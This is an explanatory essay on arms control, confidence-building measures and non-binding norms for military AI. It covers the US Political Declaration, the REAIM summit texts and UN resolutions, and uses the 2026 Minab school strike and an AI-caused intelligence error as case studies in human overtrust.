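# Arms control, confidence-building measures and norms for military AI

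## What in military AI can be limited, and by what means?

Military AI is any artificial intelligence that armed forces use, and much of it is not used in weapons. *AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers algorithms for recruiting and promotion as well as for surveillance, early warning of attack and combat. They describe AI as a widely used general-purpose technology, like the computer or the internal combustion engine.

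Military AI is hard to limit because inspectors can't count it the way they count missiles. Governments that want to reduce its dangers therefore have to limit something narrower, such as its use in choosing targets, its use in a particular stretch of sea, the way it is tested, or its sale abroad. They have tried political declarations, summits, exchanges of information, rules for encounters between forces, unofficial talks and export controls. Diplomats have also discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would cover only part of military AI.

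Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines AI as tasks that machines perform and that people once believed needed human intelligence. He points out that what counts as AI under this definition keeps changing. Chess programs, for example, were considered AI until they won, and then were considered ordinary programs. He advises discussing specific uses, which seems sound for anyone drafting an agreement, since a text about "AI" in general may soon describe something else.

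### Drones, autonomous weapons and decision aids

News reports often run together three things that raise different problems.

A remotely piloted drone has nobody aboard, but a person steers it over a radio or satellite link and decides when it fires. It may contain no AI.

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human input after someone switches it on. Some follow fixed rules, such as the guns with an automatic mode that warships have carried for decades to defend against incoming missiles. Most current concern is about machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from patterns in training data instead of from rules a programmer wrote.

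A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions, such as targets to strike, to a human who decides. It does not fire weapons itself. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military runs on software from the company Palantir. It combines intelligence and helps commanders pick targets, which ordinary aircraft or missiles then strike.

A vehicle can perform some functions autonomously and not others. An uncrewed boat might steer itself around other ships while a person ashore controls its gun. A software update could let the boat control the gun too, without changing how the boat looks. Horowitz notes that an observer cannot directly see how much autonomy a system has.

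### What can go wrong

Accidents are the most obvious danger. Machine learning works badly when training data are scarce or when conditions differ from those in the data, and both problems arise in war. No military, for example, has a large dataset of real nuclear attacks on which to train an early-warning system. CNAS describes systems that outperform people in the laboratory and then fail badly when the environment changes. Competition increases the danger, because a military that expects its rival to field a system first has a reason to cut test and evaluation, the trials that show what a system does and how it fails. The rival has the same reason, so both end up with weapons they have not properly tested.

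Horowitz himself gives the best reply to this worry, which is that militaries want their equipment to work. He reports that the difficulty of validating AI has been a key obstacle to its adoption in the American forces. The worry and the reply can both be right at different times. CNAS observes that the pressure to hurry is greatest just before and during a war.

A second danger is that an adversary misreads what a machine does. A government can tell a ship's crew to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", as CNAS put it, and a sensible crew will know roughly what that means. An autonomous boat follows its programming even when it no longer suits the situation. (CNAS wrote in 2021 that no AI could understand guidance so broad. Language models can now interpret such an order, but that falls short of showing good judgement in a standoff.) The other side sees only a boat behaving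 strangely and must guess whether the cause is an order, a fault or a hack. Blaming a software error afterwards may not convince anyone. The result could be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through accident or misreading. By 2021, drones had already figured in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

Speed could also push commanders to hand control to machines against their wishes, because a commander who keeps people in charge might lose to one who does not. Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to follow. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if a competitor's machines made decisions faster, even bad ones. Decision aids can create the same pressure as autonomous weapons.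 But Horowitz argues that software that spots a missile launch sooner would give a leader more time to think.

AI also spreads to new actors because so much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Later adopters may want it for their own reasons. Horowitz argues that autocrats often distrust their soldiers, and that machines would let a few loyalists run large robotic units from a central post. Restraint among the first few military powers would not bind such governments, let alone armed groups.

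### Trust ahead of the machine, and behind it

The remaining danger is overtrust. Users may leave a judgement to a machine when they are better placed to make it themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when their training and other, fully valid indicators contradicted it. In 2003 US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their operators put too much trust in the system's identification of friend and foe. Horowitz also cites the 2009 Air France crash, but it fits less well because the autopilot had already disconnected when the crew lost control.

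Horowitz argues more broadly that trust in a technology and its reliability change separately. When a technology is new, people tend to overestimate how well it works, and automation bias is common. Accidents and disappointment follow, and trust may then fall below what the improved technology deserves, which Horowitz calls a trust gap. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, and the delay in adopting them probably hurt their army. More recently, soldiers in a survey preferred close air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. With experience, people's beliefs become calibrated and roughly match the technology's performance.

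Horowitz thinks the early, overconfident period is the most dangerous for stability between nuclear powers. He offers the sequence as a notional model and admits exceptions. Some technologies skip the hype phase, an accident can set adoption back, and a little distrust may be healthy in someone watching for missile attacks. He and Lauren Kahn also found that overconfidence was concentrated among people who know a little about AI, which suggests that training helps. If so, much of the risk would remain under any ban on hardware.

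A near miss in the spring of 2026 shows that overtrust in AI can be dangerous even when no autonomous weapon is involved. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst with special operations command had relied on an AI chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. American forces prepared to board the ship, and Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, adds that aircraft were already deployed. Officials then found the mistake and called off the operation. The story rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026),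 and one of them said that the report "almost started a war". That may be too strong, since a boarding is not yet a war, but Chinese commanders would have had no way of knowing that a chatbot's error had caused it.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, after an error that nobody caught in time. Published death tolls differ. O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including 123 children, according to *в США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе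 в Иране* (2026) in the Russian business daily Vedomosti.

O'Connor reports that US forces, with Maven's help, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. That rate alone does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because planners may have prepared much of the list beforehand. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that operators have very little time for such review.

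The error most likely came from an old record. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* relays New York Times reporting that the school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and that the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry blamed outdated targeting data. Shafirko (2026), in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, writes that an American analyst had noticed the change at the site years earlier but recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. This account needs some caution because it comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources by way of a Russian state outlet. If it is right, a person had caught the mistake, but the correction never reached the commanders.

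AI's role is disputed. Bloomberg reported in September that the internal inquiry found old intelligence, late satellite imagery and excessive trust in AI, and EconoTimes cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. US officials had earlier said AI was probably not to blame, according to New York Times reporting cited on Science Friday. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because software that passes on a stale database entry as a recommended target may be working as designed, and the people reading the recommendation may still have trusted it too much.

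It is also unclear what part Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, played in the Iran strikes. US Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played at Minab. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026), published by The Next Web, reports that he added that the use did not violate company policy because a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a human made the final call. The Pentagon could settle much of this by releasing its findings, which members of Congress demanded in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release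 findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had still not done so by 26 November.

If Amodei and Petraeus are right that a human made the decision, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered this strike, because such a treaty concerns weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The law of armed conflict applies, and the UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That law requires attackers to check their targets, but it doesn't limit how old a satellite image can be or set a minimum time for reading a machine's recommendation.

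Taking AI away would not have eliminated this kind of error either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, using virtually no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing routines can speed up the error. He worries most about whether anyone checks the results afterwards.

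### What states can agree to do

States can commit themselves in several ways, and an example at sea illustrates the differences. Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. One night, one navy's boat turns towards the other's frigate and does not respond to radio calls. The frigate's captain has a few minutes to decide whether to shoot.

Arms control means limits that states agree to place on developing, possessing, deploying or using weapons. The two governments might have agreed to put no missiles on uncrewed boats, or to keep the boats thirty kilometres from each other's ships. The captain would then know that the boat was breaking the agreement or had malfunctioned. Each side gives up something useful, so each wants verification, meaning evidence of whether the other is complying. Radar can check a distance, and an inspector can look for a missile launcher, but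 inspecting the hull cannot show whether the boat follows a rule that a person must approve every shot.

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a state's actions easier for others to interpret without reducing its forces. The first navy could announce where its boats will train, fit them with a signal that marks them as uncrewed, and staff a telephone line in case one goes astray. Horowitz, following the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, lists four common forms: sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, setting "rules of the road" for operations, and limiting readiness and operations. The last overlaps with arms control. Horowitz expects an agreement to share information about autonomous systems to work best in peacetime. But he cautions that disclosure might expose a capability or help a rival make its own AI more reliable.

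A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, and it can grow out of practice without a written document. If two navies' uncrewed boats have for years turned away one nautical mile from each other's ships, a captain will expect the next boat to do the same and will assume it is faulty or hostile if it keeps coming. If a navy ignores the habit, the other will be less willing to assume an innocent explanation next time.

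Soft law is written down but not legally binding. Both governments might publicly endorse a text in which they promise to test their boats and train the people who run them. An endorsing state does not sign or ratify anything. One example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and which sixty countries have endorsed by Horowitz's count. It would give the captain little help that night, but it could have mattered earlier, when the first navy was deciding how thoroughly to test the steering software.

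These categories overlap. "Soft law" refers to a text's legal force, not its content, so states can put a confidence-building measure in either a non-binding text or a binding agreement. A government can impose export controls without a rival's consent, because they restrict what its own companies may sell. Such controls might keep these boats out of a third navy's hands, but they do nothing about the two navies already in the strait.

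A failure like Minab is harder to prevent with any of these tools. The stale record was in one military's own files, so a foreign captain could not have seen it and a hotline would not have corrected it. Promises about testing, training and review address that kind of error most directly, but outsiders have great trouble checking whether a military keeps them.

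## What does the Political Declaration ask of states?

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* consists largely of promises about testing, training and review. The United States presented a draft on 16 February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, and released a revised text that November. The revised text fills two pages in the copy kept by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It lists ten measures, lettered A to J, that states "should" carry out, followed by six commitments that endorsing states "will" carry out, starting with implementing the ten measures.

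The Declaration covers far more than weapons. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop it, and Chris Jenks, a law professor who advises the US Army, go through it line by line in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They read "military AI capabilities" as including systems for payroll, promotions, intelligence analysis and decision support. Target-recommending software such as Maven therefore falls under the Declaration. They also stress that the Declaration adds nothing to any state's legal obligations.

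### The ten measures

Under Measure A, states should make sure their armed forces adopt and implement the principles. To do this, a defence ministry would issue a policy and put somebody in charge of it. An outsider can look for the policy, but it is much harder to see whether anyone follows it. Compliance with most of the other measures is hard to see for the same reason.

Measure B asks for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep the use of AI within international law. Steene and Jenks suggest other steps, such as a channel for reporting violations. An outsider can often find out whether a state has a legal review procedure, but governments rarely publish the reviews. The measure also asks states to "consider" how AI might help protect civilians, which they could do without taking any further action.

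Measure C asks senior officials to oversee AI with "high-consequence applications". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 gives an idea of what this involves. With some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Anyone can read the directive, but not the decisions made under it. C covers development and deployment but, as Steene and Jenks point out, not use. The Declaration has no definition of "high-consequence" either, so a ministry could decide that software which only recommends targets falls below the line. (The drafting is a little careless here. C refers to "such weapon systems", but no weapon systems come before it.)

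Under Measure D, states should take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias. Some bias is intended. For example, an army short of linguists may want its promotion software to favour them. To check whether a state has followed the measure, an outsider would need the software's error rates for different groups of people, which a ministry has no duty to release.

Measure E, under which "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care", is the vaguest of the ten. If an accident happened and the government published its inquiry, outsiders might learn that someone had been careless.

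Under Measure F, defence staff should be able to see and audit a system's methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. A ministry that buys its software would have to write this access into its contracts. Steene and Jenks state explicitly that F gives no such access to anyone outside a state's own defence establishment.

Under Measure G, states should train operators, and the commanders who approve their actions, to understand what a system can and cannot do and to guard against automation bias. A government could show that it does this by publishing its course or letting a foreign officer sit in. But evidence of training is weak evidence that operators will avoid the bias, because training did not prevent it in the experiments that Horowitz cites.

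Measure H calls for military AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses", which is awkward for general-purpose models. In Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, explained the worry that a military might design AI for one use and later move it to a different setting without changing it. For example, a navy that built an uncrewed boat for open water should reconsider before sending it into a crowded strait. States need not publish a system's intended use. If they did, outsiders could compare it with where the system was deployed, which would make H the easiest measure to check.

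Under Measure I, states should test systems rigorously throughout their life and check that those which keep learning have not lost critical safety features. Testing should be stricter where failure would do more harm, so a payroll program needs less testing than a missile. Test results would be the best evidence for an outsider, but an enemy could also use them to learn where the system fails, so militaries have good reason to keep them secret.

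Under Measure J, states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets with automatic monitoring that can trigger self-destruction faster than a person could. A navy could demonstrate its boat's off switch to foreign observers, but they would learn only that it worked that day with the software installed at the time.

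One of the six commitments is to "release appropriate information" about how a state implements the Declaration. The commitment sets no deadline and names no recipient, so a state could publish almost nothing for years and still say it was complying.

### From twelve practices to ten measures

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the February draft's twelve practices. The main changes from that draft follow.

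| Subject | Draft, February 2023 | Final text, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No mention |
| Human judgement | Care includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" alone |
| Off switch | Engineers build in the ability to deactivate a system | "Appropriate safeguards", with deactivation as an example |
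| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement them | States adopt and implement them |
| Senior oversight | "All" high-consequence AI | "All" is gone |
| Auditing | Auditable methods and data, with no auditor named | Transparent to, and auditable by, relevant defence staff |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |
| Protecting civilians | Legal reviews | Legal reviews, and states consider how AI could help |
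| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to exports | No mention |

The nuclear clause was the best-known part of the draft and made the headline of DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. According to Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, it was dropped because many of the states negotiating the final text did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. The objection therefore came from states that dislike nuclear weapons, not from a nuclear power that wanted to automate its arsenal.

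Depp still regrets the loss of the clause, but its removal probably made little practical difference. The only nuclear-armed states that endorsed the final text in November 2023 were the United States, Britain and France, and SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) records that all three had already made the same pledge in a 2022 working paper. Depp wanted Washington to take the clause instead to China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

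Depp considers the remaining changes either improvements or trivial, which seems too generous. The final text does improve on the draft by mentioning automation bias. But the draft called for systems that people can switch off, whereas a ministry could satisfy the final text with some other safeguard. The phrase about human judgement is also gone, and Depp explains only that negotiators haggled over individual words, not who wanted it removed. He is also wrong that the final text abandons the promises to keep talking and to recruit other states, since both are among the six commitments.

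### Who endorsed it

Months after unveiling the declaration, the United States had still announced no endorsing states, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note that appeared in the American Journal of International Law in late October. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states by Steene and Jenks' count, or 31 by Depp's. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a statement of 13 November, names 45 governments besides the United States. Soon afterwards, Vergun (2023), *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, from the Pentagon's news service, gave a total of 47, and by March 2024 there were 54.

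Horowitz's more recent figure of sixty may include states that joined later. It may instead count the sixty countries that attended a meeting on the Declaration in March 2024, 14 of which had not endorsed it.

China has not endorsed the Political Declaration, although some web pages list it as an endorser. It is not on the State Department's list, and Wang reported its absence at the time in the South China Morning Post article *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*. The confusion may come from the REAIM summit's separate "call to action", which China accepted the same week the United States unveiled its draft declaration.

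Russia has not endorsed the Declaration either. According to Depp, neither had India, Pakistan, Israel, Norway (a NATO member) or the Philippines as of March 2024. He thought the United States might base autonomous systems in the Philippines. More than half of the endorsing states are European, but Libya, Malawi and Singapore have also endorsed it. The absences limit what the Declaration can do about inadvertent escalation. If an American boat met a Chinese frigate in a strait, only the United States would have promised to test its software.

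### One meeting and three working groups

The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) counts 161 participants. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), 46 endorsing states and 14 observers took part, and they divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered the technical measures on defined uses, testing and safeguards (H, I and J). Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered care, auditing and training (E, F and G). Austria led the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, senior officials and bias (B, C and D), even though it was also pressing for a binding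 treaty on autonomous weapons.

The agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's practice. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief architect of the Pentagon's online Responsible AI Toolkit, presented it to the delegates and later spoke of "incredibly positive feedback". The groups were to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025.

That second plenary does not seem to have taken place. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in early 2026, states that the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025. The same month, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* described the Declaration's capacity-building (help for less experienced militaries) as work "previously done" and proposed that REAIM take over some of it. The Declaration did not prevent Austria, Canada or Portugal from calling the next meeting,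 but apparently none did.

The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn from the Declaration, which has no procedure for leaving, but it seems to have neglected it. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a rapid US shift from multilateral leadership to a more isolationist position. In December 2025, the United States was one of five states that voted against a UN resolution on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and the only limit it sets on AI is "any lawful use", according to Just Security. That standard fits measure B, but most of the other measures call for more than legality, such as adequate testing.

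However, much of the Declaration goes back to ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, during Trump's first term.

### Criticisms and results

Critics attacked the draft on the day it appeared. Michael Klare, in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), objected that any state could endorse it, claim to obey it and then violate it "with impunity". An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", because it seemed designed to undercut a treaty. Stewart responded to such complaints in *Arms Control Today*, arguing that the Declaration and a treaty were compatible and that governments should agree on what AI is before they write binding law about it.

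Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* made another common complaint in its title. The final text is also open to this complaint, because six of its ten measures contain "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks reasonably reply that one text has to cover both payroll and missiles, so the effort must vary with the danger. But each ministry decides for itself what is appropriate, and nobody outside can require it to explain its decision.

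A third objection is that one power wrote the text. Officials told Breaking Defense that the United States had no "monopoly on good ideas", and the other states got the nuclear clause removed. The collapse of the process in 2025 suggests that they had less success in making it their own. The UN secretary-general's 2025 report, as summarised by Bruun and colleagues, also relays a worry that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the wider effort. Stewart answered that governments also need somewhere to discuss military AI privately with each other.

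It is hard to find a defence ministry that changed a weapon, a test or a training course because of the Declaration, although Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said after the plenary that it was "not just a piece of paper" and was about what states do. NATO members had already accepted similar principles in 2021, and the American reviews and toolkit were separate Pentagon projects. Depp warned early on that talks among states that already agree only write down an existing norm. An effect would be more likely in countries that had no policy before they endorsed the Declaration, but they have published little to show one. The enthusiasm for the toolkit suggests interest but doesn't show that anyone adopted it.

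The American record since then is discouraging. If Bloomberg's account of the Minab inquiry is right, US forces trusted AI too much, the failure that measure G addresses. Outsiders cannot tell whether the training was inadequate or was good and did not help, and they know about the finding only because somebody talked to a reporter.

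## What have the REAIM summits and UN resolutions achieved?

The Political Declaration relied on one government and stalled when that government lost interest. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have a broader base. The Netherlands and South Korea began them in 2023, and the main host has changed each time. Companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside officials. *REAIM 2023*, published by the Government of the Netherlands, reports 2,000 attendees from 100 countries at the first summit, in The Hague.

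Each of the three summits has produced a text that governments may endorse. None of the texts is legally binding or creates a body to check what endorsing states do.

### Three texts

The first text, REAIM's Call to Action (2023), mostly lists things that its endorsers "recognise". They concede that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will lead to. One of its 25 points describes a real dilemma. A military that adopts AI late may fall behind, but one that adopts it before enough testing may do harm by accident. The text's remedy is to exchange more lessons. Its firmest promise is to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with AI. Human rights experts and academics objected at the time that the text was not binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones, according to Reuters reporting in the South China Morning Post's *US, China,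 other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

REAIM's Blueprint for Action, from the Seoul summit in September 2024, is more specific. It names five uses that deserve particular attention: weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Software such as Maven therefore falls within its scope. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2025) identifies three points in the Blueprint as important for future norms: human control over the use of nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance. Including data governance seems generous, because the Blueprint only notes that states need to discuss data further, whereas the Call to Action had sought controls on data quality from the earliest design phase.

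The commitment on nuclear weapons was a bigger step. Endorsing states agreed that humans should keep control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Negotiators had removed much the same promise from the Political Declaration a year earlier. The Blueprint adds that the promise is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which probably helped with states that had feared that regulating such weapons would legitimise them.

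The third text, REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026), came out of a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Much of it lists practical tasks for defence ministries. States should write testing into their procurement rules, limit each system to the uses for which they have tested it, keep audit trails and set up incident reporting. Operators should have a structured familiarisation period before using a system in operations. The text also encourages ministries to name a responsible official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer".

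It also has the most detailed list of confidence-building measures of the three. States could share their methods for legal review, hold joint table-top exercises, visit each other's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. For the two navies in the strait, the crisis arrangement would mean a telephone line. But the measures are voluntary, and several apply only "where consistent with national security".

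The Pathways also state that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The dispute over the strike on Minab, which came 23 days after the summit ended, concerns this kind of software. The United States had not endorsed the text, which would have only partly covered the case anyway. Its paragraph on data deals mainly with tampering and loss, while the Minab record seems to have been out of date. The provision on incident reporting is more relevant, because the analyst's correction reportedly never reached the target database.

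### Fewer endorsements

| | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
| Endorsing states | Nearly 60 | About 60 | 35 at the close, later 45 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| Human control over nuclear use | No mention | Included | No mention |

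The number of endorsements for the 2026 Pathways depends on the date of the count. On the summit's last day, 35 of the 85 governments attending had endorsed the text, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 three weeks later, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* has 45. Counts for the earlier texts vary too. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) gives 57 for the Call to Action, while Reuters reported more than 60. Harjani's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (2026) gives nearly 60 for the first text and around 60 for the second.

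Support therefore held steady between 2023 and 2024 and then fell by about a quarter. Part of the fall may come from lower turnout. Lee reported in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* that 96 governments sent representatives to Seoul. About 60 endorsements from 96 governments is a little over 60 per cent, and 45 from 85 is a little over half. This is still a decline, but a smaller one than it appeared from the first-day figure.

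Roughly two-thirds of the states on the Spanish list are European. The only ones with nuclear weapons are Britain, France and Pakistan. Pakistan, Norway and the Philippines had not joined the Political Declaration as of March 2024, so the summits do reach some governments that the American text did not. The United States, Russia, India, Israel, Poland and the three Baltic states are not on the list.

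Several attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. RSIS adds that the organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025 and that the delay reduced momentum. Three summits are too few to show how much each of these causes mattered, but Afina's explanation is consistent with the most detailed text attracting the least support.

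Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments see the case for limits but do not want to limit themselves while their adversaries stay free. This worry is a little odd, because the text uses "as appropriate" so often that it would not constrain any army. Governments that did not endorse it may have expected allies, courts or their own voters to cite it against them later.

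### Why Washington and Beijing declined

Neither government seems to have given an official reason for declining the Pathways. The closest American statement dates from November 2025, when the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI. Its delegation warned that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" that would put AI under central control (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The objection was to the resolution, not the summit, but the Pathways take note of that resolution, so accepting them would have meant giving at least faint approval to something the United States had opposed three months earlier.

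China's official account is a Foreign Ministry statement, available in English in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, urged countries to stop pursuing absolute military advantage, always keep weapon systems under human control and let the UN play its part. He did not explain why China would not endorse the text. The preference for the UN is only weak evidence of the reason, because China had also recommended working through the UN in 2023 and endorsed the Call to Action anyway.

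Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, suggests more motives in an article summarised by Geopolitechs. He argues that China distrusts vague phrases such as "responsible use", fears rules that would lock in the Western lead, and wants room to develop its own systems while it catches up. He also argues that the United States wants to protect its lead, write rules only with like-minded states and keep its position on autonomous weapons ambiguous.

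Vagueness cannot be China's main objection, because the one text it endorsed was the vaguest of the three. Its wish for room to develop would better explain why it stopped endorsing the texts once they became more specific. Jin's account of American motives describes a rival in a Communist Party newspaper, and it concerns "binding" rules, but the Pathways are not binding. He also says both countries face the problems that compliance is hard to verify and that the technology moves faster than the rules, but these problems already existed in 2023, when both countries signed. The change of administration in Washington more likely explains the American reversal, since the new administration also let the Political Declaration lapse.

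The United States and China have discussed military AI with each other despite staying out of the Pathways. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is a weaker standard than the human control Li had asked for in A Coruña, because a person who approves a machine's recommendation without reading it is still involved.

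### What the Global Commission wanted

The summits also have an expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM. Horowitz was one of its commissioners, according to the Dutch think tank HCSS. The Commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, with five core recommendations. By RSIS's reading, two of them entered the Pathways:

- States should anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law.
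- They should adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.

Three did not:

- States should conclude a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
- They should set up a permanent mechanism for dialogue.
- They should create a central network of experts to help less experienced countries.

A ministry can carry out the first two by itself and at its own pace, but the other three would require it to accept a legal limit or pay for a new institution. RSIS thinks cost explains why the dialogue mechanism and the network dropped out. Part of the network idea survives in the Pathways, which encourage regional centres of excellence and directories of contacts but put nobody in charge of them.

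RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on their arsenals. That explains why they might refuse a binding agreement, but not why even the Blueprint's non-binding sentence disappeared after the United States had endorsed it in 2024.

### At the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote but resolutions on such subjects are not binding. Resolution 79/239, adopted in 2024, led to a report in which the secretary-general gathered the views of states and others. Resolution 80/58, from December 2025, called a three-day meeting to discuss that report.

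The UN resolutions have attracted far more support than the summit texts. In the First Committee, which handles disarmament, the draft of resolution 80/58 passed by 166 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions according to Klare, or 163 to 5 according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The opponents were Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi and the United States, which had supported the previous year's resolution. The margin was wide in large part because the text requires so little. It urges states to pursue "national, regional, subregional and global efforts" and to keep talking, and a government can vote for that without changing how it tests its systems.

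A separate text on AI in nuclear command systems, which became resolution 80/23, divided states much more. The Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina and Burundi. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, according to RSIS.

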